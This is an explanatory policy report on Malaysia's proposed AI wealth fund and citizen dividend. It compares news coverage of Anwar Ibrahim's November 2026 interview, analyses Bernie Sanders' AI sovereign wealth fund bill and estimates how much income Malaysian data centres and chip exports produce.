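# Malaysia's proposed AI wealth fund and citizen dividend

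## What did Anwar Ibrahim propose, and what has been decided?

Malaysia's AI wealth fund is a proposed state fund that would share the economic gains from artificial intelligence (AI) with the country's citizens. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim raised the idea in a television interview on 25 November 2026. He said he had told two ministries to study it, and he cited a proposal by the American senator Bernie Sanders. The study is the only step the government has announced.

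A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments that a state owns and holds for a public purpose. The state puts money in, a manager invests it, and the government or the fund's rules set how much to pay out each year. The payout rate is that amount as a share of the fund's value. A citizen dividend is a regular cash payment from a public fund to every citizen, or every eligible citizen. The term can mislead in Malaysia because the Employees Provident Fund (EPF), the compulsory retirement scheme for private-sector workers, also pays a yearly "dividend". Citizens don't have to deposit money to receive a citizen dividend, whereas EPF members earn theirs on their own savings.

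A country can have a wealth fund without a citizen dividend, and vice versa. Khazanah Nasional, Malaysia's existing sovereign wealth fund, pays no dividend to individuals, and many governments give people cash from ordinary tax revenue. For illustration, a fund that held RM10 billion and had a payout rate of 4% would have RM400 million a year to distribute, or about RM13 (a little over US$3) for each of Malaysia's roughly 30 million citizens.

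### The interview

Anwar was speaking on *Dialog Negara* ("National Dialogue"), a programme on the state broadcaster RTM's TV1 channel. *Anwar jawab persoalan dasar, keputusan kerajaan malam ini* (Sumali, 2026) had previewed the broadcast that afternoon as a special edition, "Behind the Decisions…", in which the prime minister would answer questions about government policy. Anwar also talked about the next election, religious claims in politics and self-appointed experts on social media. He therefore first presented the AI wealth fund to the public as an answer in a long interview, which is a much lighter commitment than a budget speech or a bill.

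The fullest accounts are two reports by the national news agency, Bernama, published by Free Malaysia Today: *Govt studying wealth fund to share AI gains with people* (2026) in English and *Kerajaan kaji tubuh dana kekayaan AI untuk manfaat rakyat* (2026) in Malay. According to both, Anwar had assigned the communications and digital ministries to examine what Malaysia could do. Both also mention Sanders's proposed law to create an AI fund and pay dividends to Americans. Sanders introduced that bill on 18 June 2026, and it aims for 50% public ownership of the biggest AI companies (Fortune, 2026). Anwar said he agreed in principle and saw no need to wait for legislation. He compared the matter to the minimum wage, which multinational companies resisted at first but then had to obey, and added that Malaysia already set firm conditions for investors.

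Anwar's reason for wanting a fund was inequality. A Bernama photo caption paraphrased him as saying that AI can deepen inequality as it spreads, so governments have a growing need to distribute the benefits of growth more widely. In the published remarks, he gave no figures for this and did not say which Malaysians he expected to fall behind.

Anwar had raised this worry ten days earlier in Manila. According to The Star's *Anwar warns against tech giants dominating AI development, governance* (2026), he said that Asean, the association of Southeast Asian states, must not let the commercial interests of a handful of global technology giants shape the future of AI. He was talking then about control over the technology rather than money, which was his subject on *Dialog Negara*.

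### How the English and Malay reports differ

The two Bernama reports went online within twenty minutes of each other and agree on the substance, but they differ on details that matter for working out what Anwar committed himself to. The Malay column below is translated, except for the words in brackets.

| Point | Bernama in English | Bernama in Malay |
|---|---|---|
| Stage reached | The government "is studying" a proposal | The government "will study" it (*akan mengkaji*) |
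| Task of the ministries | To examine possible options | To carry out a detailed study of steps that could be taken |
| Role of Sanders' proposal | Anwar was "citing" it | Steps "such as" or "like" it (*seperti cadangan*) |
| Acting before a law exists | "We can start engaging now" | "Not even waiting" for the law (*malah tidak tunggu*) |
| Gains to share | Those that AI generates | Those that the country obtains from AI |

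In the English wording, Anwar cited Sanders' bill but did not call for Malaysia to copy it. The Malay is a little more ambiguous because *seperti* can introduce either an example, which would make Sanders' proposal one of several things the ministries might look at, or a model, which would make it the kind of measure they should be working towards. Either way, the sentence is Bernama's paraphrase. Anwar is quoted directly only as saying that he agrees in principle, without specifying the principle. The most natural reading is that some of the wealth from AI should reach the public through a fund. The quotation is too general to show that he supports a 50% stake in AI companies.

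Both reports mention a dividend only when describing what Sanders wants for Americans. For Malaysia, Bernama wrote more loosely of a fund that would let people "share in" the gains, or of benefits that the people would "also enjoy" (*turut dinikmati*). A fund that paid for rural broadband or retraining could fit that description without paying citizens any cash. A citizen dividend is a reasonable guess at what Anwar had in mind, given the example he chose, but he has not promised one in any published remark.

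The English and Malay reports differ on what happens before a law exists. The English report uses the word "engaging", which suggests talks, presumably with the multinational companies Anwar turned to in his next sentence. The Malay quotation has no such verb. It reads "Dari segi prinsip, saya setuju malah tidak tunggu tentang undang-undang", roughly "In principle I agree, and indeed [we are] not waiting on the law", and leads straight into an example about conditions that companies must obey, which sounds firmer than talks. The Malay version is probably closer to what he said on air, since it keeps his unfinished grammar and Bernama's editors had to supply missing words in brackets. But it is also vaguer, and the English translator may have made sensible guesses about his meaning. The difference matters because ministers can open talks with companies whenever they like, whereas a compulsory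 charge needs legal authority.

The Star's *Govt exploring setting up AI wealth fund for Malaysians, says PM Anwar* (2026) was published at 10.16 pm, before either Bernama report appeared on Free Malaysia Today. It used the most cautious wording of the evening, reporting that the government "will study whether to set up a fund". That wording is the safest description of where things stand, because Anwar endorsed a principle and ordered a study, and nobody has reported a cabinet decision.

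### The two ministries, and the one nobody mentioned

The Communications Ministry and the Digital Ministry were a single ministry until Anwar split them in December 2023. The Communications Ministry, under Fahmi Fadzil, is responsible for telecommunications and broadcasting. It oversees the broadcaster RTM, which aired the interview, and the news agency Bernama, which reported it. It also oversees the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission, which licenses and regulates phone, internet and broadcasting companies. The commission runs the Universal Service Provision (USP) Fund, which takes a 6% charge on communications companies' revenue and spends it on rural connectivity. The ministry therefore has some experience of taking money from technology companies for a public purpose, although the USP Fund builds infrastructure and does not invest the money or pay it to citizens.

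Fahmi had spoken about the economics of AI earlier in November, at a festival of ideas in Putrajaya. He said the government was committed to stronger policies, support structures and high-speed digital infrastructure, to protect Malaysians and make sure the country took full advantage of AI's economic benefits, according to Awani's *Kerajaan komited lindungi rakyat Malaysia, manfaatkan sepenuhnya faedah ekonomi AI* (2026). Anwar raised the separate question of how households would get a share of those benefits. Fahmi may well be the minister who has to explain the fund in public, because he is also the government's spokesperson, the role in which Alhadjri (2026) quoted him in August in *Fahmi says govt may discuss call for equal funding 'in future'*.

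The subject falls more obviously under the Digital Ministry. Its agencies include the National AI Office, which coordinates AI policy, and the Malaysia Digital Economy Corporation, which attracts and supports technology investors. At the end of June 2026, Anwar launched an action plan, Malaysia Digital 2030, and made the ministry the lead agency for turning Malaysia into an AI-powered nation by 2030. According to Malaysia Sun's *Malaysia launches digital action plan to drive AI growth*, the plan's targets include raising the digital economy to 30% of gross domestic product, creating 500,000 high-value jobs and saving the public sector RM4.5 billion (about US$1.1 billion). In October the ministry set out similar priorities under the 2027 budget. The Star's *Digital Ministry pushes AI nation goal under Budget 2027* (2026) listed them as the digital ecosystem, local technology talent and a workforce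 ready for the future.

These goals concern growth, skills and efficiency. To meet them, the ministry needs foreign technology companies to keep investing, and Anwar has now asked it to help work out how the public might take a share of what such companies earn. The two jobs are partly compatible, since there is nothing to share without investment, but the officials doing the study will feel the tension between attracting companies and taking a share of their earnings.

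Neither ministry sets taxes or manages a national investment portfolio. The finance ministry sets taxes, and the government-linked investment companies (GLICs) manage the state's investments. The GLICs include Khazanah, the EPF, the unit-trust manager PNB and the civil-service pension fund KWAP. Bernama's reports do not name the finance ministry or any of the GLICs as part of the study.

The finance ministry's omission is odd because Anwar is also the finance minister, as Siakap Keli's *Perkenal Undang-Undang Baharu Untuk AI Beroperasi Secara Bebas* (2025) noted in its report of his speech at a regional economic forum. He may have seen no need to announce an instruction to his own ministry, or the study may be limited to technology policy for now, with financial questions to follow. The public record does not settle which explanation is right. Without the finance ministry, though, the people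 conducting the study would struggle to go beyond describing a fund to designing one.

### What is still undecided

Six decisions separate the idea from a working fund, and the government has announced none of them.

- The source of the money. Anwar's examples point towards multinational companies, but he named no mechanism. A levy (a compulsory charge, for example on revenue), an equity stake (part-ownership of a company), a slice of existing taxes and a transfer from an existing state investor are all possible designs.
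- The size. There is no target for the fund's value or for what it should pay out in a year.
- The recipients. *Rakyat*, the word in the Malay report, means the people. It does not settle whether children would count, whether richer households would, or whether the benefit would come as cash at all.
- The manager. An existing GLIC could run the fund, or Parliament could create a new body.
- The legal form. Anwar's remark about not waiting for the law suggests that he expects legislation at some stage. Whether that means a new act, an amendment to an old one or a company under the finance ministry is open.
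- The deadline. He gave no date for a first payment, and none for the two ministries to report back. Nor is it clear that they will publish what they find.

The source of the money matters most because it constrains several of the other choices. A levy brings in cash from its first year but needs a law and invites objections from the companies that pay it. An equity stake may bring in nothing for years if the company reinvests its profits, so the fund could own valuable stakes and still have little cash to distribute.

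### The election calendar and the public response

Later coverage of the same broadcast was mostly about Malaysia's next general election, its sixteenth. Asked about the election, Anwar said it had to take place before February 2028 and would likely fall "either before or after National Day" (31 August) in 2027, according to Malaysiakini's *GE16 likely before or after National Day 2027, says PM* (2026). Sumali's *PRU16 sebelum Februari 2028* (2026), in the newspaper Utusan Malaysia, also reported the February deadline.

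The date had been a matter of dispute for months. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia GE16*, reported in September that Deputy Prime Minister Zahid Hamidi of UMNO, a partner in Anwar's government, and the opposition Islamist party PAS both wanted an early vote, possibly by November 2026. Anwar preferred to serve out the five-year term, which ends in December 2027. (The February limit follows from that, because the constitution allows up to 60 days between the end of a parliament and the vote.)

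This leaves little time to set up the AI wealth fund, because National Day 2027 falls about nine months after the interview. The two ministries would have to finish their study, the cabinet would have to choose a design, and someone would have to draft a bill and take it through Parliament. The bill would lapse if Parliament were dissolved before passing it. The annual budget is not an easy alternative, because the 2027 budget was already public when Anwar spoke and the next would normally arrive in October 2027, quite possibly after the vote. Nine months might be enough to set up a simple fund with a small first deposit, but probably not one that depends on a new charge on foreign companies. A published study or a line in a manifesto is more likely before polling day.

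Anwar is facing an election, so his proposal could also be read more cynically, as an offer of cash to every voter. He said on the programme that he wanted to keep leading the country if voters gave him the chance. But he mentioned no amount or date, and a cash promise without those details is less likely to win votes.

No minister, opposition politician, business group, economist or trade union appears to have responded directly to the proposal in the English- or Malay-language press between 26 November and early December 2026. The Chinese-language papers, which many Malaysian business owners read, may have carried comments that the others did not. The silence is weak evidence of how seriously others take the idea, because companies and unions rarely put effort into responding to a plan that doesn't specify a rate, who would pay or who would receive the money, and the election date gave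 politicians a more urgent subject.

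## What does Bernie Sanders' bill do, and how much of it could Malaysia copy?

The bill that Anwar cited would make the largest AI companies in the United States hand half of their stock to a public fund. The fund would vote the shares, and its income would help pay for a citizen dividend. Malaysia could adopt the principle and the dividend, but not usefully the tax on stock, because the companies whose shares are worth trillions of dollars are mostly American and have only subsidiaries and buildings in Malaysia.

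Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026, and it went to committee the same day. The U.S. Senate's official record lists it as S. 4825. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), a page on a legislative tracking site, showed no further step by mid-August, and nothing suggests the bill has moved since. It had no cosponsors at the start (Munis, *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*, 2026), and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) rated its chances as poor under Republican control of Congress. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the bill had less than six weeks left when Anwar cited it on 25 November 2026.

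### How the bill works

The bill would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI, which it defines as data centres, computing equipment such as chips, large AI models, or advanced robotics. The threshold is based on gross receipts, so a company above it would have to pay even if it made heavy losses. A corporate group counts as one company.

A qualifying company would then issue new shares to the US Treasury until the Treasury owned half of it. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, leaving existing shareholders with the other half. The company would pay no cash. The new shares would have to match the existing classes of stock, so if founders held shares with extra votes, the Treasury would get an equal number of those too. Any later issue, including shares that staff receive as pay, would trigger the same tax, so the public's half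 would not shrink.

Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split them from their AI business. Amazon, for example, would presumably have to separate its data centres from its shops, and the fund would receive half of the AI business and no share of the rest.

The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund run by a seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI. The Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House would draw up lists of candidates, the president would nominate commissioners from those lists, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party. A party that controlled both chambers would draw up all the lists, although Sanders' office described the names on them as bipartisan in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. For five of the seven seats, that party would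 have to consult the other party's senior committee members.

The commission would cast all of the fund's votes and put as many directors on each company's board as the fund's shares allowed. With exactly half the votes, it could block most decisions but not pass any alone. Its directors could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit, and the other shareholders would have no right to challenge them for it.

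Each year Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average market value, minus running costs. Sanders' office calls this a "5% annual dividend", but the bill only authorises the spending. Congress would still have to vote for it, and could put some of the money into health care, education or housing instead of cheques. No payout could require the fund to sell shares.

### From $7 trillion to $1,000 each

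Sanders' office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations. Five per cent of that is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 342 million Americans.

The division is right, but the fund would need $350 billion in cash every year. According to Roll Call, Sanders told reporters that the money would come from the dividends companies pay their shareholders, and he acknowledged that many AI firms make no profit. Private shareholders would own the other half of the stock and receive the same dividend per share, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to get $350 billion.

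The $7 trillion is also in dispute. A column in the Washington Examiner, *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab*, valued half of the top seven AI companies at around $2.5 trillion. The two figures probably differ because they cover different companies, since the bill includes chipmakers and data-centre owners as well as AI model developers. The table below combines both valuations with two company dividend rates. Even the lower rate, 1% of share value a year, is more than most of the largest American technology companies have tended to pay.

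| Value of the fund | Company dividends, as a share of value | Cash per year | Per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 trillion | 5% | $350 billion | about $1,020 |
| $7 trillion | 1% | $70 billion | about $205 |
| $2.5 trillion | 5% | $125 billion | about $365 |
| $2.5 trillion | 1% | $25 billion | about $73 |

The $1,000 cheque is therefore the optimistic case. Payments might eventually reach that amount if AI companies become very profitable and stop reinvesting most of their earnings, but they would probably be smaller in the first few years.

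### The argument from shared knowledge

Sanders' moral case is that AI companies built their products from other people's work. He wrote in a New York Times article, quoted in *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (Gioino, 2026), that AI rests on "our collective intelligence", meaning books, songs, journalism, computer code and conversations, which companies used without permission or payment. The bill's opening findings conclude that AI is a public resource and that the public should share in the wealth such resources generate. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has conceded part of the premise. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* quotes him as saying that the models learned from humanity's "collective experience".

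The premise is true, but it isn't enough to justify Sanders' 50% share for the public, because an AI model's value also depends on chips, engineers and a great deal of investors' money. Much of the training material also has an owner. A novelist whose book was used to train a model has her own claim to payment, which doesn't justify paying every citizen. The argument works better for the forum posts, product reviews and encyclopaedia edits that millions of people wrote for free. Nobody could work out what each of those was worth, so a flat payment to everyone is a crude but workable substitute for individual payments.

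Sanders often compares his plan with the oil funds of Norway and Alaska. In *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Leddy reports an objection from Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that those governments already owned or controlled the resource that paid for their funds. The difference is real, because a government can sell its own oil without taking anything from anyone, while Sanders' fund would start with shares in companies that other people own.

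### What the critics say

When reporters asked what would happen if the companies never made a profit, Sanders answered, "We're not buying it. We're getting it." Munis took this as his reply to the worry about losses. It is reassuring for the Treasury, because a fund that paid nothing for its shares can't lose its purchase price, but less so for a household that has come to count on the money.

The legal objection is more serious. The US Constitution's Takings Clause requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, and the bill offers none. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, the legal blog at Reason (2026), called the plan unconstitutional confiscation. It said the Trump administration's use of subsidies and regulatory pressure to acquire company stakes was also open to legal challenge, though less obviously. Supporters answer that the transfer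 is a tax, and Congress has wide powers to tax. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* defends this use of tax law; its writers had proposed an equity tax before Sanders took it up. A one-off tax of half a company has no close precedent, so it is hard to say which side would win in court.

DeHaven also argues that a government cannot regulate companies neutrally while owning half of them. It also buys from them, investigates them and sometimes sues them. Other analysts told The Center Square that the tax would drive AI companies abroad. Under the bill, a company that moved its legal home would still count as American if its old shareholders kept more than half of it, or if it was still run mainly from the United States and did significant business there. Those rules might keep existing companies from leaving, but would do little to stop founders from starting new ones in another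 country.

The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier offer a friendlier criticism in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026). They share the senator's aims but doubt that one fund can both raise money and control companies. Norway's fund owns large stakes in oil companies. They think this has made the Norwegian government depend on those companies and hold back on climate policy, without making the companies greener. They would therefore raise the money through taxes, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed charge on the energy that data centres use. For control they want an AI public option, which Harvard's Berkman Klein Center quotes them as defining as "publicly developed and operated AI models run by public institutions under democratic control".

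The bill deals with part of their worry, since its directors would have no duty to put profit first, but the dependence would remain. If the commission slowed down a profitable but harmful product, it would also reduce everyone's dividend, and people would complain to their members of Congress. The public option avoids that conflict, but it brings in no money, and somebody has to pay for the computers. For Malaysia, then, a public model would address the worry Anwar raised in Manila about a few companies controlling the technology, but not the worry about inequality that led to the fund.

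### Milder versions, from companies and from Trump

AI companies have also proposed funds. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI suggested a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and Altman told Sanders that he supported public equity in AI companies but not a 50% stake. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had also suggested national sovereign wealth funds as an option. In October it committed 5% of its shares to a smaller fund of its own, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. The money might go to charities or be paid directly to "specific populations". The company would own the fund and choose who benefits, so citizens would have no vote and no right to payment.

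The same week, Elon Musk promised one SpaceX share to every child in America. Two days later, President Trump said that companies building data centres should pay a "dividend" to the communities around them, according to Reuters' *Trump says companies should pay 'dividend' to communities* (2026). Trump named no rate, and the stated purpose was to win support for unpopular data centres. The payment would be closer to compensation for neighbours than to a citizen dividend.

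It is less clear whether any other government is considering a national AI dividend. Schena (2026), who has studied sovereign wealth funds for nearly 20 years, wrote in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* that Canada, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and several other countries had begun to include AI-focused funds in their long-term plans. Schena did not say that any of these funds would pay citizens. Funds that invest in AI to build a national industry are a much more common idea than funds that distribute the proceeds, but Malaysia may not be the first country outside the United States to consider distributing them.

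### Parent companies and subsidiaries

The stock tax relies on Congress's power to order American companies to issue new shares regardless of their charters, which the bill does explicitly. Malaysia's Parliament can make rules for companies incorporated in Malaysia, but it cannot make a company incorporated in Delaware issue shares to a Malaysian fund.

A foreign AI company usually operates in Malaysia through a subsidiary, a separate local company that it owns. The subsidiary may lease the land, employ the technicians and pay the electricity bill. The AI models, the brand and most of the customer contracts normally belong to other parts of the group.

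Suppose a subsidiary spends RM1 billion a year running a data centre, and its parent pays it those costs plus 5%, giving it a profit of RM50 million before tax. If the Malaysian fund owned half of the subsidiary, and the subsidiary paid out all its profit, the fund would receive at most RM25 million, or less than RM1 per citizen. The same computers might be earning the parent many times as much from customers around the world, but that money would not appear in the subsidiary's accounts. The tax authorities can object if the parent pays less than an independent company would charge, but even a fair fee for running a data centre doesn't include a share in the value of the AI model inside it.

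A levy on revenue has the same problem if it counts only what the subsidiary earns. A charge on something physical, such as electricity use, avoids it because the meter is in Malaysia regardless of which company books the profit. Warren's energy tax and Trump's payments to host communities would therefore be easier to copy than Sanders' bill, the only one of the three that Anwar mentioned. Sanders' definition of an AI data centre could still help, because an inspector could check whether a site meets it without seeing the parent's accounts. The site must be able to draw more than 20 megawatts and have either very high-powered server racks or liquid cooling.

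Malaysia would get less voting power too. Half the votes in a subsidiary might give it a say over water use or local hiring, but not over which models the parent builds or how it releases them. The tax would also face the same legal objection in Malaysia, because Article 13 of the constitution forbids the compulsory acquisition of property without adequate compensation. A company that had to give up half of a subsidiary for nothing would certainly cite it.

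Malaysia could still buy shares in the parent companies on the stock market. But this would use public money, so Sanders' answer that the government would get the stock rather than buy it would no longer apply.

The payout rule is easier to copy. Paying out a fixed percentage of a fund's average value is simple to write into law and would work the same way in ringgit, provided the fund had assets and enough cash coming in. The bill's principle is also easier to copy, and it is the only part Anwar has endorsed.

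### The people an American fund leaves out

The bill's findings state that the wealth AI generates "must benefit humanity", but its payments would go only to Americans. That restriction is hard to defend if the case for the fund is that AI companies used the whole world's knowledge, because the models were also trained on Malaysian newspapers, Malay-language websites and the English that Malaysians write online. The fund would also take in a small part of Malaysia's own AI economy. If it owned half of a parent company, it would indirectly own half of that company's interest in its Malaysian data centres, and profits from those data centres would help fund the payments to Americans.

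This objection to an American fund is also an argument for a Malaysian one. If nobody in Washington plans to pay Malaysians for their part in training the models, their own government has a reason to try. The sum per person is modest. Sharing the $350 billion Sanders hopes for among the world's roughly 8.3 billion people would give each of them about $42 (RM170) a year, or around $1.3 billion in total for Malaysia's 30 million citizens.

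The claim is against companies whose stock Malaysia has no power to take. It is also no stronger for Malaysians than for Indonesians or Filipinos, who also wrote part of the internet but whose countries have fewer data centres to charge. A levy on data centres in Johor would need a different justification, namely that the companies use Malaysian land, power and water and should pay the public for them. This argument owes little to Sanders and is narrower than his, but it concerns resources that Malaysia controls.

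## How much AI wealth does Malaysia produce, and who receives it?

Malaysia has approved close to RM400 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, but data centres add far less to the country's income. The Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA) projected in *Malaysia breaks investment record with RM426.7 billion in 2025* that they would contribute RM14.1 billion in 2025. That is about 0.7% of gross national income, which the Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal Outlook 2026* (2025) put at RM1,960 billion. Shared equally among 30 million citizens, it would come to RM470 each, but people and companies already receive it as wages, rent or profit. The larger profits come from selling AI services, and most of these profits go to companies abroad.

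### Approved, built and planned

An approval records what a company intends to spend, often over several years. The official totals differ because officials count different lists of projects.

| Approved investment | What it covers |
|---|---|
| RM144.4 billion | 25 projects with tax incentives, 2021 to March 2025 |
| About RM226 billion | 27 projects that the Data Centre Task Force had approved by December 2026 |
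| RM34.6 billion | 33 data-centre and cloud projects, first quarter of 2026 |
| RM385.7 billion | Data-centre-related approvals, on the widest count |

Data centre investment in Malaysia had reached RM144.4 billion by March 2025, the trade ministry, MITI, said that July (Bernama, *Data Centre Investment Surges To RM144.4 Bln By March 2025*). Malaysia had approved 143 projects by the middle of that year (The Vibes' *Liew*, 2025), so well over a hundred were approved without that incentive. The economy minister gave the task force's total in Awani's *Malaysia sasar capai negara AI inklusif, mampan menjelang 2030* (2026), and the quarterly figure comes from Bernama. Aliran's *Is Malaysia an AI nation or just another AI landlord?* (2026) gives the widest count, which is consistent with the "nearly US$100 billion" since 2021 in CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*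 (2026). The lists probably overlap, so adding them would count some projects twice.

Actual spending is much harder to establish. MIDA's chairman has said that 84.9% of approved manufacturing projects are complete or under way, according to The Star's *Malaysia breaks investment record with RM426.7 bil in 2025, up 11% year-on-year* (2026), but that figure excludes data centres, which count as services. Comparing approvals with the money that arrived gives a rough check. Approvals in information and communications alone came to RM152.9 billion in 2025, according to Bernama's *MDEC Secures RM87.4 Bln Digital Investments In 2025, Driven By AI* (2026). Foreign direct investment in the whole economy that year was RM66 billion, according to *What the numbers tell us about Malaysia's data centre boom* by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because approvals include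 some domestic money and projects typically take one to two years to build, but the gap is too wide to treat approvals as spending.

Electrical capacity is a better guide to how much data center infrastructure exists. The ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), which monitors the region's economies, counted about 505 megawatts in operation in 2024. AMRO's *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026) put the total at 860 to 1,000 megawatts by the end of 2025 and projected 3,000 to 4,000 by 2029. Companies had applied for more than 11,000 megawatts of power by December 2024, so many of the planned data centers will probably never be built.

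Johor, the state next to Singapore, had almost no data centres in 2020 and about 80% of national capacity by 2024. The area around Kuala Lumpur has more sites, but most are small. Pinsent Masons counted 76 of Malaysia's 187 operating and planned data centres in Johor, and named TikTok, Nvidia and Microsoft among the investors there. Mallesons' *Navigating data centre opportunities across APAC* lists US$23.3 billion of investment by four American companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle). According to *Behind Malaysia's Data Centre Boom*, a book from the Singapore institute ISEAS, Chinese customers may use at least as much capacity as American ones if the count includes space they rent in other companies' buildings. A fund that charged only American companies would miss much of the industry.

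### Why an announced investment is not income

When a company spends RM1 billion on imported servers, statisticians add RM1 billion to investment and subtract RM1 billion for imports, so gross domestic product (GDP) does not change. Malaysia gains from building the data centre and, later, from running the servers. AMRO estimates that only about 30% of the value added from a data centre's capital spending stays in Malaysia, mostly with construction firms and makers of cement, steel and glass.

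The imports are large enough to show in national figures. Malaysia's current-account surplus, roughly what it earns from abroad minus what it pays out, fell from RM16.7 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to RM300 million in the second (The Star's *Growth still steady, says BNM governor*, 2025). The central bank governor attributed the rise in imports mainly to data-centre construction and upgrades (VietnamPlus' *Malaysia invests in data centres to boost exports*). He expected the centres to recover some of this spending by selling computing services to foreign customers.

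Google's latest project follows the same pattern. On 4 November 2026, three weeks before Anwar's interview, the company promised to invest US$15 billion (RM61 billion) in Malaysia in 2027 and 2028. Its first Malaysian data centre, at Elmina in Selangor, is already running, and it plans more, according to SoyaCincau's *Google to build new data centres in Port Dickson, Puncak Alam, Serendah* (2026). Google expects construction to add US$1.1 billion to the economy, either in total over the two years, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌150亿美元扩建马来西亚数据中心和云业务 总理安瓦尔亲自站台* (2026), or on average each year, according to Abd. Halim and Nizam's *Pelaburan RM61b Google buka 37,000 peluang pekerjaan setiap tahun* (2026). The two-year contribution is therefore either 7% or 15% of the investment. Both are well below AMRO's 30%, perhaps because AI chips take up so much of the budget.

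Google also forecasts more than 37,000 jobs a year during construction, as 凤凰网 reported. It expects the finished sites to support more than 9,000 jobs, with wages averaging 45% above the national median, according to The Express Tribune's *Google unveils $15 billion data centre investment in Malaysia* (2026). AMRO found that a typical data centre has only 30 to 50 permanent staff. Twenty buildings with 50 people each would employ 1,000, so Google's 9,000 almost certainly includes contractors and suppliers. Such forecasts depend heavily on what the forecaster counts. In 2024, a Google-commissioned study predicted 26,500 jobs from a US$2 billion investment and related programmes, nearly three times the 9,000 now forecast, for less than a seventh of the money (GovInsider's *Google announces US$2 billion investment in Malaysia*).

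Some benefits are more concrete. Google is putting US$160 million into shared waterworks in Negeri Sembilan, which will supply residents as well as its data centre. Anwar said on 1 December that he had proposed the arrangement and that the government "did not have to make the investment" (AsiaOne, *Anwar*, 2026). Google also promised to train 800,000 Malaysians over five years (Lee, *Google commits another US$15 billion to expand data centre operations in Malaysia*, 2026). Anwar suggested training 600 engineers and data scientists in the first year and 1,500 in the next, so most of the 800,000 will presumably take short courses.

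### The money from one data centre

The subsidiary in the earlier example has costs of RM1 billion a year, including wear on its equipment, and makes a profit of RM50 million. Its foreign parent keeps the income from selling AI services. The table assumes that the subsidiary runs a 100-megawatt data centre in Johor at an average load of 70%. The figures for water use and staff come from AMRO, and the prices and pay are assumptions.

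| Yearly payment | Amount | Main recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 613 million kilowatt-hours at 45 sen | RM276 million | Tenaga Nasional (TNB), the national power company, and its suppliers |
| Water, 4.2 million litres a day at RM5 per 1,000 litres | RM8 million | The state water company |
| 50 permanent staff at RM8,000 a month | RM5 million | Workers |
| Company tax at the normal 24% | RM12 million | The federal government |
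| Profit after tax | RM38 million | The foreign owner |

The remaining costs are mostly rent, maintenance and depreciation of machines. Whoever sells the land makes a one-off gain, and state and local governments collect smaller yearly charges. AMRO estimates that about 70% of a data centre's operating expenses becomes Malaysian income, mainly through leases and utility bills. This is much higher than the 30% for construction, presumably because the estimate leaves out the cost of the servers.

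Electricity brings in about twenty times as much as water and wages combined. Much of that pays for gas and coal, but some becomes profit for TNB, whose large shareholders include Khazanah, PNB and the EPF. A little of the money from data centres therefore already reaches Malaysians through their savings. Anwar said in the same December speech that the government was considering higher tariffs for very profitable companies, particularly data-centre operators and multinationals, so that households would not have to pay more. The government expects data centres to use a third of Malaysia's energy by 2035.

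### Tax breaks and the minimum tax

Many data centres pay less than the normal 24% corporate tax rate. The main incentive is the Digital Ecosystem Acceleration Scheme (DESAC). According to AMRO, a new company can choose to pay tax at 10% or 15%, or to deduct an extra 60% or 100% of its capital spending from its taxable profit. The percentage depends on conditions such as local hiring and green technology. Existing companies can deduct an extra 30% or 60%.

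For the Johor subsidiary, a 10% rate would cut the yearly tax from RM12 million to RM5 million. A 60% allowance on qualifying equipment could save it more. If the company spent RM1 billion on such equipment, it could deduct RM600 million from its taxable profit, equal to twelve years of profit, provided the rules let it use the whole amount.

Malaysia's minimum tax was meant to limit such breaks. Since January 2025, multinational groups with worldwide revenue of at least €750 million have had to pay at least 15% tax on their Malaysian profits, and the government collects any shortfall. If taxed at 10%, the subsidiary would appear to owe another RM2.5 million.

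In practice the subsidiary might owe nothing. The tax follows international rules that exempt some profit, based on a group's payroll and physical assets in the country. The exemption for assets is 7.4% of their value in 2026 and falls to 5% by 2033. At the 2026 rate, buildings and machines worth RM1 billion would exempt RM74 million, more than the subsidiary's entire profit. A group that also makes large profits from advertising or software in Malaysia could still owe something, because the calculation pools all its Malaysian companies. But the tax is lightest for companies with many machines and low profits, as data centres usually are, so an AI wealth fund could not count on it for much money.

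### Chips, and companies that use AI

Malaysia also earns money from AI by making electronics. The International Monetary Fund named it among Asia's top four net exporters of AI-related hardware, along with South Korea, Taiwan and Thailand (W.Media's *Data centers keep steady Malaysia’s 2026 GDP*, 2026). Electronics exports helped the economy grow by 6% in the second quarter of 2026 (Business Today's *BNM*, 2026).

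This industry supports far more workers than data centres do. The information and communications technology sector, which includes electronics factories as well as telecoms and software, employed 1.25 million people in 2024 and paid them RM90.1 billion, according to the Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia Digital Economy, 2025* (2025). That pay is more than six times what MIDA expected data centres to contribute in total. Only part of the sector relates to AI, and many of the large chip plants have foreign owners. But if "AI gains" include the chip boom, Malaysians already receive a good share of them as pay.

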